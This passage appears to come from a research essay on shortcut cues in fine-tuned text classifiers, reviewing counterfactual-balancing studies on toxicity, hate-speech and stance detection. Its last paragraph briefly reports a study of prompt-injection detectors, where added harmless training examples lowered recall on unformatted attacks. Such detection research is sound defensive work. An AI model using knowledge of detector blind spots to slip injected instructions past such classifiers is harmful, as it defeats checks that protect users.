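In result A, the cue accounts for 27 of the 35 points lost. In result B, it accounts for none, even if the classifier visibly relied on group names. Balancing could also increase the loss if the new category shares the cue, such as urgency in scams.

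All four classifiers need the same number of training examples, since extra data could help on its own. The researchers should also compare recall at the same false positive rate, because balancing can make a classifier stricter. Ravuru and Srivastava applied one method for reducing BERT's reliance on cues in CivilComments to two lists of cues. One list included the names of most of the identity groups, and the other was a list of insults. BERT was more accurate with the first list on harmless comments about all eight groups, but less accurate on toxic ones.

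No published study appears to have run this full design on fine-tuned text classifiers, but several have run parts of it. Garg, Perot and colleagues started from a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2% (*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, 2018). They trained new classifiers, using a type of network older than BERT, to give a sentence the same score when one of 35 identity words replaced another, then tested them on 12 other identity words.

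With the strongest version of this training, swapping one of the 35 words for another in a harmless comment changed the score by 0.002 on average, down from 0.140. For the 12 other words, the change fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so neutralising the 35 words did little for these 12. However, the researchers left the 12 words out of the balancing but apparently not out of the training data, and they didn't measure recall on new groups.

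*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) describes a system that learns to judge whether a text is for or against a subject, partly from altered examples designed to break misleading associations. The system outperformed an ordinary fine-tuned model on unseen subjects, and the altered examples contributed to its performance. But the study measured their contribution on familiar subjects in one dataset and on unseen subjects in another, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance on a given unseen subject came from those associations.

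Calabrese and colleagues added synthetic hate speech with balanced targets and insults to Gemma's training data, which raised its accuracy on attacks against new targets by only 2 to 4 points. They did not train a control on those targets, and the synthetic posts resembled the test posts in style.

Kale and Vishwanath's test on prompt injections used probes, but its design was otherwise nearly the same as the proposed one. It compared familiar and new applications, and training data with and without added harmless examples. In new applications, the added examples lowered recall on unformatted attacks but raised AUC, so recall alone would have been a misleading measure of the effect of weakening the shortcut.
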